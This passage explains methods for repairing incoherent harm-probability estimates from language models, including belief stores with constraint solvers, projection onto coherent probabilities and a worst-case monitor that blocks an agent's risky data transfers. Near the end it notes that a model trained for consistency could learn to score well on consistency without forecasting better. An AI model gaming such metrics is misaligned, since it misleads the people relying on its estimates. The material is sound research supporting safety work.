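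The design bans training signals that depend on the effects of the predictor's answers, but it still allows the methods above. A betting loss appears to be compatible with the ban because it depends only on the answers and their logical links. A calibration anchor can use records of past injuries in a fixed dataset, and a developer can add later outcomes to the dataset for a future training run. But the developer is not allowed to choose between versions of the predictor by deploying them and comparing the harm or prediction errors that follow.

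Bengio and colleagues don't report training a predictor and leave empirical validation to future work. Their design doesn't start from an existing language model, but they suggest that fine-tuning one with this objective could give early evidence of whether the approach improves safety and accuracy.

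## Repairing yes-or-no answers with a belief store and a constraint solver

An operator can also record the model's answers and correct the record when answers contradict each other, without changing the model's weights. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system, built around a model that answered yes-or-no questions about animals and plants. The corrections removed most of the contradictions and made the answers more accurate. But the system only labels statements true or false, and rounding a harm estimate of 0.05 to "false" discards the number that has to be compared with a refusal threshold.

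### How the store and the solver work

BeliefBank has four steps:

1. The software asks the model a yes-or-no question and stores the statement, the answer and the model's confidence, for instance "a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9.
2. It adds rules with weights, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", 0.8.
3. A solver looks for the cheapest set of truth values. Changing a stored answer costs the model's confidence in it, and breaking a rule costs the rule's weight.
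4. When a new question arrives, the software puts three stored beliefs about the same subject into the prompt as context.

The third step is to solve a weighted MaxSAT problem. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) describes the usual form, in which every solution must satisfy the "hard" clauses and incurs a penalty for each "soft" clause it breaks. In BeliefBank all the clauses are soft, including the model's own answers.

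Suppose the store contains "This mixture releases a toxic gas" as true, with confidence 0.9, and "Someone in the room is endangered" as false, with confidence 0.6. A rule with weight 0.8 states that if the mixture releases a toxic gas, someone in the room is endangered. The solver has four options:

| Toxic gas | Someone endangered | What it gives up | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | The answer about danger | 0.6 |
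| True | False | The rule | 0.8 |
| False | False | The answer about the gas | 0.9 |
| False | True | Both answers | 1.5 |

The solver picks the option with the lowest penalty and changes "someone is endangered" to true. If the model had been 0.85 confident that nobody was endangered, that change would carry a penalty of 0.85. The solver would instead break the rule, for a penalty of 0.8, and leave the two contradictory answers unchanged. A designer who is certain of the rule can make it a hard constraint. The solver must then choose between penalties of 0.85 and 0.9, so it again marks someone as endangered.

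### What the solver and the feedback each contributed

The test data contained 12,525 true-or-false facts about 85 animals and plants, along with 2,612 rules. The questions arrived in ten batches, and the solver ran after each one. The table shows F1 and consistency after the last batch, measured as in the semantic-loss experiments on this dataset.

| System | F1 (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
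| Model alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Feedback, random beliefs about the subject | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Feedback, beliefs most likely to clash with the answer | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Solver and feedback | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The solver did most of the work, and adding feedback to it raised the F1 score by only 0.8 points.

Consistency improved much sooner than accuracy. After the first batch, the solver had raised consistency from 73.2% to 98.2%, but the F1 score only from 69.2% to 72.3%. The store then held roughly 15 facts per animal or plant, compared with about 147 at the end. With few linked answers, a solver can remove a contradiction but has little evidence about which answer is wrong. A harm estimator with four related questions per request would have the same problem.

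The data also suited the method. The model recognised about 98% of the true facts but accepted many false ones, including "A poodle is a bathroom", so a false belief usually clashed with several true ones. When the model called a pine both a plant and a vertebrate, the solver rejected "vertebrate", because rejecting "plant" would also have contradicted "a pine is a tree". Kassner and colleagues also labelled only some facts by hand and derived the rest from the rules, so the rules largely agreed with the answer key by construction, which nobody can arrange for rules about harm.

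### Rules from a classifier or from the model itself

BeliefBank needs someone to supply the rules. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) presents ConCoRD, which gets them from a classifier that predicts whether one answer entails or contradicts another. ConCoRD discards predictions below a confidence cut-off, and a second setting controls how much weight the model's answers get relative to the rules.

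On the BeliefBank facts, ConCoRD raised the F1 score of a larger version of the same model from 0.855 to 0.931. With the hand-collected rules, the score was 0.905, so the classifier's rules worked better here even though they contained errors. On questions about pictures, ConCoRD raised one model's accuracy from 65.6% to 70.6% and another's from 78.4% to 80.4%.

Mitchell and colleagues also found that the solver was biased against statements with many consequences. If "the mixture is toxic" entails twenty other statements and the model wrongly answers no to a few of them, the solver can satisfy the most total weight by marking "the mixture is toxic" false. They added a bonus for cases where a statement and its consequence are both marked true, which improved the results.

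*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, in which the model also writes the supporting claims. For each possible answer, the model generates statements that would entail it, then statements that would entail those, up to five levels deep. The software then queries the model separately on whether each statement is true and whether each inference holds. It adds the negation of every statement, and a MaxSAT solver revises the resulting graph.

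On three sets of science questions, consistency rose from 86–88% to about 96%, while accuracy changed by one point or less. The solver took under a millisecond per question. Building the graph took about ten seconds with parallel calls and several minutes without, which is slow for a check that must finish before the user sees a reply.

REFLEX also shows how much the outcome depends on the scale of the weights. The model's raw scores cluster near 0 and 1, so the software rescales them, using different settings for statements and rules. Those settings would turn the gas example's weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 into about 0.41, 0.03 and 0.0008. Breaking the rule would then carry the smallest penalty, so the solver would break it and count nobody in the room as endangered. An operator should therefore tune the weights on cases with known answers before trusting a repair.

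### Solvers over language-model claims in 2026

Newer systems use the solver mainly to find conflicts and leave the repair to another step. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) gave models a set of facts and rules, followed by several related questions. The model could answer that the facts entailed a statement, contradicted it or left it unknown. After each answer, a solver checked whether everything so far could be true together. If not, it returned a small set of conflicting claims, and the model revised its answer or withdrew an earlier one. After two failed attempts, the answer became "unknown".

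| Method, with DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy | Question sets without contradictions | Relative run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answers | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Written reasoning first | 84% | 60% | 1.16 |
| Majority vote over 20 samples | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Solver, clashing answers become "unknown" | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Solver, model repairs the clash | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

Voting gave slightly more accurate answers than the solver but left contradictions in more than a third of the question sets. The solver barely changed the share of "unknown" answers, so the models did not become consistent by declining to answer.

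BeliefBank's rules and ConCoRD's classifier can also miss conflicts among three or more claims. For example, any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three: "The mixture is releasing toxic gas into an occupied room", "Toxic gas endangers everyone in a room" and "Nobody in the room is in danger". *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) therefore uses a language model to judge whole groups of claims. Its software narrows an inconsistent group to a minimal conflict and deletes as few claims as it can to break all the conflicts it finds.

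When asked to clean up the whole list at once, models often removed too many claims. On one dataset with about 28 claims per case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 62% of the valid claims this way and 96% with the step-by-step method. On another dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better without the step-by-step method. Deletion poses a particular risk for harm estimates because the deleted claim may be the warning about the danger.

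Better models have also weakened the case for using solvers to raise accuracy. In *From Errors to Proofs*, Sarkar (2026) had models translate 77 scheduling, seating and similar problems into formal rules for a solver. The stronger of two models got 98.7% right by reasoning in text but 89.6% with the solver and repairs, because it often mistranslated duty rosters. The solver helped more with problems that had no solution. The weaker model invented solutions to 79% of these when it received only an error message, but to 7% when it received the exact set of conflicting constraints.

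All these tests used statements or problems with definite answers, and none of the three systems returns a probability. Salla and colleagues leave probabilistic logic to future work.

### A confident error in the store

Because the solver gives more weight to confident answers, a confident mistake can overturn correct ones. Suppose the store wrongly contains "This mixture is harmless" with confidence 0.95, and the model correctly answers "People should leave the room" with confidence 0.7. Under a rule with weight 0.8, nobody needs to leave if the mixture is harmless. The solver changes the correct answer because the penalty for doing so is 0.7, compared with 0.8 for breaking the rule and 0.95 for changing the wrong answer.

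A second correct answer can reverse this. If the model also answers "The mixture gives off a dangerous gas" at 0.7, and another rule with weight 0.8 makes that incompatible with the mixture being harmless, the penalty for keeping the error is at least 1.4. The penalty for giving it up is 0.95, so the solver restores both correct answers. This works only if the software has kept the original answers and the model gave the second one independently. With feedback switched on, the prompt for the second question might include "This mixture is harmless". If the model then denies that there is a dangerous gas, the store won't contain the second correct answer that the solver needs to fix the error.

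Kassner and colleagues saw this happen with an early wrong answer. With "A poodle is not a mammal" in the prompt, the model changed its correct answer that a poodle is a dog. They also found the opposite failure, in which many weak clues overrode a correct belief. The stored beliefs included that rats have tails and catch mice, and enough rules applied to such beliefs led the solver to conclude that a rat is a cat.

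Strong wrong beliefs are also common among REFLEX's failures. In a sample of 50 wrong answers, about 30% involved a false belief that the solver failed to correct, because the model's confidence in it was too high or the contrary evidence was weak or missing. In one case, the model assigned high confidence to the statements that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water, and the solver changed a correct answer to agree with them.

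In a store that serves many users, an error about one chemical could affect every later request that mentions it. Feedback added little once the solver was running, so an operator could omit feedback and ask each harm question in a fresh session. Human corrections can also spread to other beliefs. When a person fixed an average of six wrong beliefs after BeliefBank's first batch, the final F1 score and consistency each rose by two points beyond the direct effect of those fixes.

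### What happens to a harm estimate of 0.05

Before using any of these solvers, the software must turn each probability into a true-or-false answer and a confidence. A harm estimate of 0.05 becomes "false" with confidence 0.95. Estimates of 0.11, 0.13 and 0.40 also become "false", so you can't tell from the output which of them exceed a refusal threshold of 0.12. Refusing only when the harm is "true" amounts to a threshold of about 0.5.

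Converting probabilities to true or false also hides incoherence. In the running example, the raw answers are 0.10 for serious injury (H), 0.09 and 0.06 for its two routes, and 0.85 for no serious injury. They become false, false, false and true, which satisfies every rule, so the solver repairs nothing even though the probabilities still don't add up correctly. The store keeps the original confidences, but these are the same incoherent probabilities.

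Converting coherent probabilities to truth values can produce a contradiction. Suppose H has a probability of 0.60, divided equally among ten exclusive routes with 0.06 each. H becomes "true" and every route becomes "false", which breaks the rule that an injury must happen by one of the routes. The penalty is 0.60 for changing H and 0.94 for changing a route. If the rule's weight is 0.8, the solver changes H to "false", and a likely injury disappears from the record.

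Solver repair is therefore better suited to the factual questions behind a harm estimate, such as whether two chemicals react, than to the estimate itself. The software could put the repaired answers into a separate prompt that asks the model for the probability of harm.

### Computing probabilities from the same rules

The same weighted rules can yield probabilities if the software adds up the weights of all the possible worlds instead of choosing the best one. This is marginal inference. ConCoRD's formulas already define the weights. Each true statement multiplies a world's weight by its odds, p/(1 − p), and each broken rule with probability r multiplies it by 1 − r. Leaving out ConCoRD's tuning settings, the gas example gives:

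| Toxic gas | Someone endangered | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 9 × 0.67 = 6.00 |
| True | False | 9 × 0.20 = 1.80 |
| False | False | 1.00 |
| False | True | 0.67 |

The weights sum to 9.47, and the worlds in which someone is endangered make up 6.67 of that, so the probability of danger is 0.70. If the model is 0.85 confident that nobody is endangered, the probability of danger is 0.39. The solver's output changes from "true" to "false" between these two cases, but the system would refuse in both because both probabilities are well above a threshold of 0.12.

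*R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) applies this kind of inference to a guard model. Separate classifiers score a text for categories such as self-harm, and weighted rules link the categories to one another and to the label "unsafe". In one example, the rules raise the probability of "unsafe" from 0.48 to 0.63. Across six safety datasets, the method's average score for ranking unsafe texts above safe ones was 0.869, compared with 0.816 for using the highest category score alone. This ranking score does not measure whether texts given a probability of 0.12 are unsafe 12% of the time. One of the paper's methods for setting the rule weights uses only simulated category scores, which contain no information about how often real texts are unsafe.

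Twenty categories and the label "unsafe" have about two million possible worlds. Splitting the categories into four groups of five, and adding "unsafe" to each group, reduces the total to 256. A similar grouping cut the time for R²-Guard's reasoning step from 0.112 to 0.006 seconds per text without changing its average ranking score. Grouping leaves out links between categories in different groups, so a designer should keep closely related harms together.

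When a language model has to find the rules, calling it can take more computation than the inference. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) calculates the probability of each claim in a long answer from the passages that support or contradict it. In the paper's example, one passage supports a claim, another contradicts it more strongly, and the claim's probability is 0.32. A third passage that contradicts the second raises the probability to 0.59. On biographies with human labels, the method reached an F1 score of 0.83 with Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 0.73 for the best methods that only asked the model for a verdict.

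A typical biography had 31 claims and up to 93 passages, so checking every claim against every passage could take 2,883 calls, while the simpler methods needed about 31. Comparing the passages with each other could add about 8,600 calls and did not improve the results. Marinescu and colleagues also start every claim at a probability of 0.5. That would suit harm estimates poorly, because any harm without evidence would stay at 0.5 and trigger a refusal. The starting value should be the model's own estimate or a known base rate.

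Even with sensible starting values, marginal inference can distort estimates that were already coherent, because, like a rule-enforcing layer, it treats them as independent evidence. For example, the earlier estimates were 0.03 for death and 0.05 for "death or serious injury", with a hard rule that the first entails the second. Treating these estimates as independent puts most of the probability of death in worlds where "death or serious injury" is false, and the rule removes those worlds. The probability of death falls to about 0.0015, a twentieth of the original estimate, while the other rises slightly to 0.051. Learning the rule weights from recorded outcomes could reduce this distortion, whereas moving the answers to the nearest coherent set would leave both estimates unchanged.

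## Repairing probabilities by moving them to the nearest coherent set

Projection replaces an incoherent set of probabilities with the coherent set closest to it. It needs no training and no further calls to the model, and it doesn't change estimates that are already coherent. Closeness is usually measured by the sum of squared changes, which exactly one coherent set minimizes.

### The running example, repaired

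In the running example, the rules leave only two numbers to choose. If the first route to injury (H1) gets the new probability a and the second (H2) gets b, then serious injury (H) must get a + b and no serious injury (N) must get 1 − a − b. The software looks for the a and b that minimise

(a + b − 0.10)² + (a − 0.09)² + (b − 0.06)² + (1 − a − b − 0.85)²

At the minimum, both derivatives are zero, which gives 2(a + b) + a = 0.34 and 2(a + b) + b = 0.31. Adding the equations gives 5(a + b) = 0.65, so a + b is 0.13, a is 0.08 and b is 0.05.

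| Event | Raw answer | Nearest coherent answer | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H: serious injury | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.0009 |
| H1: first route | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.0001 |
| H2: second route | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| N: no serious injury | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.0004 |

The squared changes sum to 0.0015. The repair raises H above the refusal threshold of 0.12, so software that reads H now refuses a request it would have answered before. Software that reads N or adds up the routes refused the request before the repair and still does, because both now imply 0.13. The decision no longer depends on which number the software reads, but the calculation doesn't show that refusing is right.

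The decision still depends on which questions are on the list. If nobody had asked about N, the repair would have put H at 0.117 and the system would have answered. If the list contained only H and N, H would be 0.125. Asking about N in three wordings and entering 0.85 each time would raise H to 0.139, because the calculation counts every wording as a separate question. An operator should average the probabilities across wordings of the same question before repairing the set.

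Kotawala gives one-step formulas for the simplest rules. For an event and its negation, each answer moves by half the gap between their sum and 1. For a partition, the software subtracts an equal share of the excess over 1 from every outcome, so it would take 0.375 from each of four estimates that sum to 2.50.

Longer lists need an iterative method such as alternating projections, which satisfies one rule at a time and repeats until the numbers stop changing noticeably. In the running example, making the routes add up to H moves H from 0.10 to 0.117, and making H and N sum to 1 then moves it to 0.133. The next round gives 0.128 and 0.131, and the values converge on 0.13. Rules with inequalities need the Boyle–Dykstra correction, which undoes the change a rule made in the previous round before applying that rule again. Otherwise the process could stop at a coherent set that isn't the nearest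 one. In Kotawala's tests, a repair took about a millisecond.

### Why the total error falls whatever happens

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that for every incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set with lower total error in every possible world. For squared error, projecting the incoherent probabilities onto the nearest coherent set gives such a set.

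We can represent each possible world as a point whose coordinates are 1 for the events that happen and 0 for the others. The squared distance from a set of answers to that point is the answers' total squared error in that world. Every world is a coherent set of answers, and so is every mixture of worlds.

Now draw a triangle between the raw answers, the repaired answers and any one world. The angle at the repaired answers must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from the repaired answers towards the world would lead to a coherent set even closer to the raw answers, which is impossible because the repaired set is already the closest. By Pythagoras's theorem, extended to angles of 90 degrees or more,

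(raw to world)² ≥ (raw to repaired)² + (repaired to world)²

So the total squared error falls in every world, by at least the squared distance that the answers moved. Here are the totals in the running example:

| What happens | Total squared error, raw | Total squared error, repaired |
|---|---|---|
| No serious injury | 0.0442 | 0.0427 |
| Injury by the first route | 2.3642 | 2.3627 |
| Injury by the second route | 2.4242 | 2.4227 |

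The total falls by 0.0015 each time. Predd and colleagues also proved the converse, that no other set of answers does at least as well as a coherent set in every world. Improving coherent answers further therefore requires information about the world.

The theorem holds for any continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real probability. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, notes that later work extended the theorem to scores that aren't sums over questions, and proves it under a condition weaker than continuity.

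The geometric proof requires the coherent set to be convex, which fails when the list includes conditional probabilities. Take the probability that the asker is malicious, the probability of harm given malice, and the probability of both. The answers 0.2, 0.5 and 0.10 are coherent, and so are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.06. Their averages are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.08, which are not coherent because 0.4 × 0.3 is 0.12. An operator can keep the guarantee by asking only for the probabilities of events, such as "the asker is malicious and someone is seriously injured", and not for conditional probabilities.

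### The error on H alone can rise

The theorem applies to the total squared error over all the questions, but the refusal decision depends on H. If nobody is injured, the squared error on H rises from 0.0100 to 0.0169, and the total still falls because the combined error on the other three answers falls by more than that. If someone is injured, the squared error on H falls from 0.810 to 0.757.

On average, the repair makes H more accurate only if the true probability of injury is above 0.115, halfway between the old and new values. We can't tell from coherence whether it is. The repair is more likely to help if the model judges H better through the related questions than when asked directly.

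A lower squared error also doesn't guarantee better decisions at a threshold. Suppose a claim is true and the model gives it a probability of 0.55 under one wording and 0.15 under another. Projection sets both to 0.35, which lowers the total squared error from 0.925 to 0.845. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the first answer was right before the repair, and both are wrong after it.

This may be what happened when Dragonevskiy tested projection as a lower-compute alternative to training against betting losses. The test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model's raw answers to 206 pairs of factual questions. On pairs made of a claim and its negation, the repair raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2%. On pairs that put the same claim in two formats, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 46.8%. Dragonevskiy attributes the fall to forced agreement pulling answers that were close to guesses further from the truth. The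 whole test had 412 answers, so the fall amounts to about a dozen answers at most and could be chance. The model was also guessing on many of these questions, and a stronger model might benefit more.

### Weights and other distances

An operator who trusts some answers more than others can give them more weight, by minimising

Σ w_i × (new answer_i − raw answer_i)²

In the running example, a weight of 3 on H and 1 on the rest gives H 0.117, H1 0.073, H2 0.043 and N 0.883, so the system answers. Any weight on H above 2.25 would also make it answer. The guarantee then covers only the weighted total. In this example, the unweighted total rises from 2.364 to 2.421 if an injury happens by the first route.

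The weights should therefore reflect evidence about which answers are reliable. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, analyse a case in which the right weights are known, where each estimate is a frequency in a separate set of independent trials. The coherent values that best explain all the data then come from weighting each question by its number of trials, using a logarithmic distance instead of a squared one. If 300 cases gave 0.10 for H and 100 other cases gave 0.85 for N, the result for H is

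(300 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.15) / 400 = 0.1125

With equal numbers of cases, it would be 0.125, on the other side of the threshold. A language model's answers don't come with case counts, so an operator would have to estimate their reliability another way, such as from the model's errors on past questions of each kind.

The choice of distance matters most for rare harms. Hess and Levine describe one that matches the logarithmic score. Moving a raw answer q to p adds

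p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the expected extra penalty for stating q when the true probability is p. In the running example it puts H at 0.131, almost the same as before. For a partition it lowers every outcome by the same amount in log-odds, whereas the squared distance subtracts the same amount of probability. Suppose a model's answers for four exclusive outcomes sum to 1.07:

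| Outcome | Raw answer | Squared distance | Logarithmic distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injury | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.934 |
| Minor injury | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| Serious injury | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.024 |
| Death | 0.01 | 0 | 0.006 |

Repairing with the squared distance sets the probability of death to zero. The theorem still holds, since the total squared error falls even if someone dies, from 1.907 to 1.886. But software that refuses when the probability of death exceeds 0.005 would refuse before this repair and answer after it. Repairing with the logarithmic distance avoids this problem because it never moves a positive probability to zero.

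The logarithmic distance also has a drawback, because it gives extreme answers more influence. If H gets 0.001 and N gets 0.95, the squared distance moves H to 0.0255, the average of 0.001 and 0.05. The logarithmic distance averages their log-odds instead, which moves H to 0.007. When an estimate is close to zero by mistake, the squared distance corrects more of the error.

Dragonevskiy used another option, a linear program that minimises the largest single change. For pairs of questions, this gives the same result as minimising the squared distance, but for longer lists it can have many equally good solutions. In the running example, it sets H to 0.125 and N to 0.875 but doesn't determine how to divide the 0.125 between the routes.

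### Coherent parts that don't fit together

Kotawala applied projection to the systems described earlier, in which different models answer different questions. Kotawala also proved that coherent parts guarantee a coherent whole only when the rules within the parts already imply every rule that connects them.

To measure how often coherent parts contradict each other, Kotawala collected answers to groups of related forecasting questions from four smaller models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Projection first made each model's own answers coherent across the group. The software then picked one model at random for each question and kept only that model's answer, so any contradiction had to come from the mixing. Over 1,876 such groups, the results were as follows, where a negative change in Brier score is an improvement:

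| Rule | Groups with a contradiction | Change in Brier score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | 94% | −0.0048 |
| Negation | 66% | −0.0137 |
| Disjunction | 43% | +0.0027 |
| Conjunction | 33% | −0.0076 |

Better models made the contradictions smaller but not less frequent. With a panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the mean distance from coherence fell from 0.118 to 0.072, but 98% of the partition groups were still incoherent.

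Kotawala also estimated how much the repair helps someone who acts on the probabilities. An imaginary bettor divides a stake among the possible outcomes in proportion to the stated probabilities, and the payoff is the natural logarithm of the share placed on the outcome that happens. Over 1,770 bets, repairing the probabilities first raised the average payoff by 0.115 nats (units of natural logarithm), equivalent to placing about 12% more on the winning outcome.

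That gain was larger, at 0.168 nats, on the 1,252 bets with exactly one winning outcome, but on those bets it fell to 0.006 nats when the bettor used a strategy that makes the probabilities coherent before betting. Repair therefore mostly benefits users who would otherwise act on the raw probabilities. A refusal system that compares H with a threshold is one such user, but because it doesn't place bets, the size of its benefit is unknown.

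The gain was also concentrated in the bets whose answers were furthest from coherence. The furthest quarter gained 0.221 nats each, while the half within 0.004 of coherence gained nothing measurable. Kotawala suggests repairing a set, or passing it to a person, only when its distance exceeds about 0.15. This rule flagged 25% of the bets and caught 91% of those with the largest avoidable losses. It would be a poor rule for refusals, because it would skip the running example, which is only 0.039 from coherence, even though repairing that example changes the decision.

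### When a rule is false

If a rule is false, the actual outcome may lie outside the supposedly coherent set, and then the triangle argument fails. In the earlier toxin example, a false rule moves accurate estimates of 0.30 for obtaining the toxin and 0.10 for serious injury to 0.20 each. If the user gets the toxin and nobody is hurt, the total squared error rises from 0.50 to 0.68. The expected total squared error rises by 0.02, which is the squared distance the estimates moved, so a larger repair adds more error when the raw estimates are right and the rule is wrong.

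Kotawala attributes the slightly worse score for disjunctions to a similar cause. The outcomes came from records, and a few apparently broke the rule, for example with A marked true and "A or B" marked false. The difference in score was small enough to be chance (p = 0.07).

Leaving out a true rule is much safer than enforcing a false one. Dragonevskiy points out that when the software enforces only some of the rules, the error still shrinks in every possible world, because the larger set those rules define still contains every possible world. An operator who doubts a rule about harm should therefore leave it out.

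### Repairing one answer at a time

Projection needs a fixed list of questions. ArbitrageForecaster, a system by Paleka and colleagues, starts from a single question and writes the related ones as it goes:

1. A language model writes questions linked to the original by a chosen rule, such as its negation.
2. The forecasting model answers each question separately.
3. The software finds the coherent answers with which a bettor could guarantee the largest profit against the raw ones, in a market that scores bets logarithmically.
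4. The system returns the new answer to the original question and discards the rest.

For a question H and its negation N, the third step averages the log-odds of two estimates of H's probability: the one given directly, and one minus the probability given for N. If H is at 0.10 and N is at 0.85, the two estimates are 0.10 and 0.15, and the repaired probability of H is 0.123.

The returned answers are not always coherent with each other, because each comes from its own set of related questions. Suppose the model gives a claim 0.5, a paraphrase of it 0.6, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 0.7. The system returns about 0.55 for the claim and 0.65 for the first paraphrase. Applying the system to its own output narrows the gap, but the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Using all ten of the paper's checks takes 49 calls per question for one round and 49⁴, or about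 5.8 million, for four. With GPT-4o mini, one round would cost about $0.02 per question and four rounds about $2,500.

Paleka and colleagues therefore tested only a few rules. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini on questions based on news articles. The violation scores are guaranteed profits in the logarithmic market, so they aren't comparable with the profits per unit of stake in earlier sections.

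| Rule used for the repair | Rounds | Negation violation | Average violation, ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.036 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 1 | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Negation | 4 | 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Same meaning | 1 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.176 |
| Same meaning | 4 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and same meaning | 4 | 0.003 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Total probability | 1 | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.172 |
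| Total probability | 4 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Repairing with negations nearly eliminated contradictions between questions and their negations, but it made the forecasts less accurate and other contradictions worse. After four rounds, the violation of the product rule for two events had risen from 0.062 to 0.131. The theorem allows this loss of accuracy because it guarantees a better total score over the question and its negation, while the system returns only the answer to the question. That answer gets worse if the model's estimate for the negation is less accurate than its estimate for the question.

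Paleka and colleagues conclude that the repairs did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other rules. This is true of the table as a whole, but one round of the total-probability repair reduced violations on all ten checks and improved the Brier score by 0.013. For harm estimates, this repair would use an unstated fact such as the asker's intent, as in the earlier example. The result justifies testing the repair on harm questions but not yet relying on it, because it comes from one small model and general news questions.

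### Refusing on the highest coherent value

An operator can also calculate the range of harm estimates consistent with the model's other answers, and refuse if the top of the range exceeds the threshold. Solko-Breslin and colleagues' worst-case monitor works this way. In another of their examples, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and sends it outside the company. File A contains confidential data with probability 0.9, the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1, and file B contains confidential data with probability 0.2.

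The leak through file A can have a probability of at most 0.1, since it requires the tool to fail. If that leak and the one through file B never happen together, the total risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30. This is the highest value any distribution allows, so a monitor that blocks at 0.30 stops the action. Assuming independence gives 0.272, so the monitor allows the action.

This method needs stated probabilities that fit at least one distribution. The running example's answers fit none, so the range for H is empty. The remedy is to treat each answer as an interval. If every answer may be off by a margin m, N implies that H is at least 0.15 − m, and the direct answer implies that it is at most 0.10 + m:

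| Margin on every answer | Lowest coherent H | Highest coherent H |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.025 | none | none |
| 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The smallest margin that works, 0.025, equals the guaranteed betting profit calculated earlier. Dragonevskiy distinguishes an empty range, which means the answers are incoherent, from a wide one, which means the model is uncertain. Projection returns a single number in both cases, which hides this difference.

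Unlike projection, the highest value also guarantees an upper limit on the probability of H itself. If the rules are correct and every raw answer is within 0.05 of the true probability, the true probability of injury is at most 0.15. The operator must justify the margin with evidence about the model's errors, and a wider margin leads to more refusals.

Calculating the exact range can require a linear program with one variable for every possible world. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with a faster approximation that may overstate the highest risk but never understates it. The approximation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average for two collections of agent tasks. On one collection, it flagged every action whose exact worst-case risk exceeded a threshold of 0.2, while a simulation that assumed independence flagged 60% of them. Because the test defined violations by the exact worst case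 and used randomly generated input probabilities, it shows that the approximation is close to that worst case but gives little evidence of how many real leaks the monitor would prevent.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues also warn that the highest value can approach 1 over a long series of actions. If each step of a 20-step plan has a 0.05 probability of causing harm, the highest coherent risk for the plan is 1, compared with 0.64 if the steps are independent. A system that uses the highest value to decide whether to refuse would block the plan at any threshold below 1, even if a single rare fault would cause all 20 harms, making the true risk only 0.05.

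## Testing whether the result is fit to decide refusals

All of these methods can produce harm estimates that pass a coherence check. An operator also needs to know whether the estimates lead to better refusals, which coherence alone cannot establish.

### What coherence says about accuracy

Models that contradict themselves less tend to forecast better. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across 15 models. But the guaranteed betting profits in their test varied by a factor of about 100, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some models may also have seen the outcomes in their training data, which would affect their accuracy scores.

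Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, the correlation between violations and Brier scores depended on the rule. It was 0.92 for the two-event product rule on questions from forecasting websites, and −0.36 for negation on questions based on news articles, where forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be less accurate.

FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* compares nine forecasting agents on 1,430 yes-or-no questions. Each agent searched a frozen copy of the web that predated the outcomes. A reviewing model then revised forecasts that did not fit together, and the size of its changes measured inconsistency. The most accurate agent, built on Claude Opus 5, needed the smallest changes, 0.96 percentage points per question, and the least accurate, built on Claude Sonnet 5, needed the largest, 2.04 points. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation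 between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. Opus 5's first place is provisional because its training data run to May 2026 and the questions cover May and June, although FutureSearch looked for leaked answers and found none.

FutureSearch's measure covers plausibility as well as coherence. In its example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These numbers are consistent with the rules of probability, but they have the absurd implication that Austria would be a target in seven out of eight such cases.

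Neither correlation shows that forcing a model to be coherent would make it more accurate, since better models may be both more coherent and more accurate. Software can also remove a contradiction without correcting the error. If it replaces the model's answer for N (no serious injury) with 1 minus the answer for H (serious injury), the pair is coherent, but the harm estimate is as wrong as before.

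Direct tests of repair have had mixed results. Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable gain in accuracy from their repairs, and warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to score well on consistency without forecasting better. FutureSearch's revisions improved the Brier scores of all nine agents by 0.0003 to 0.0031, and four of the gains were statistically significant. But the reviewing model used its own judgement about the world, so this is better evidence for getting a second opinion than for enforcing the consistency rules.

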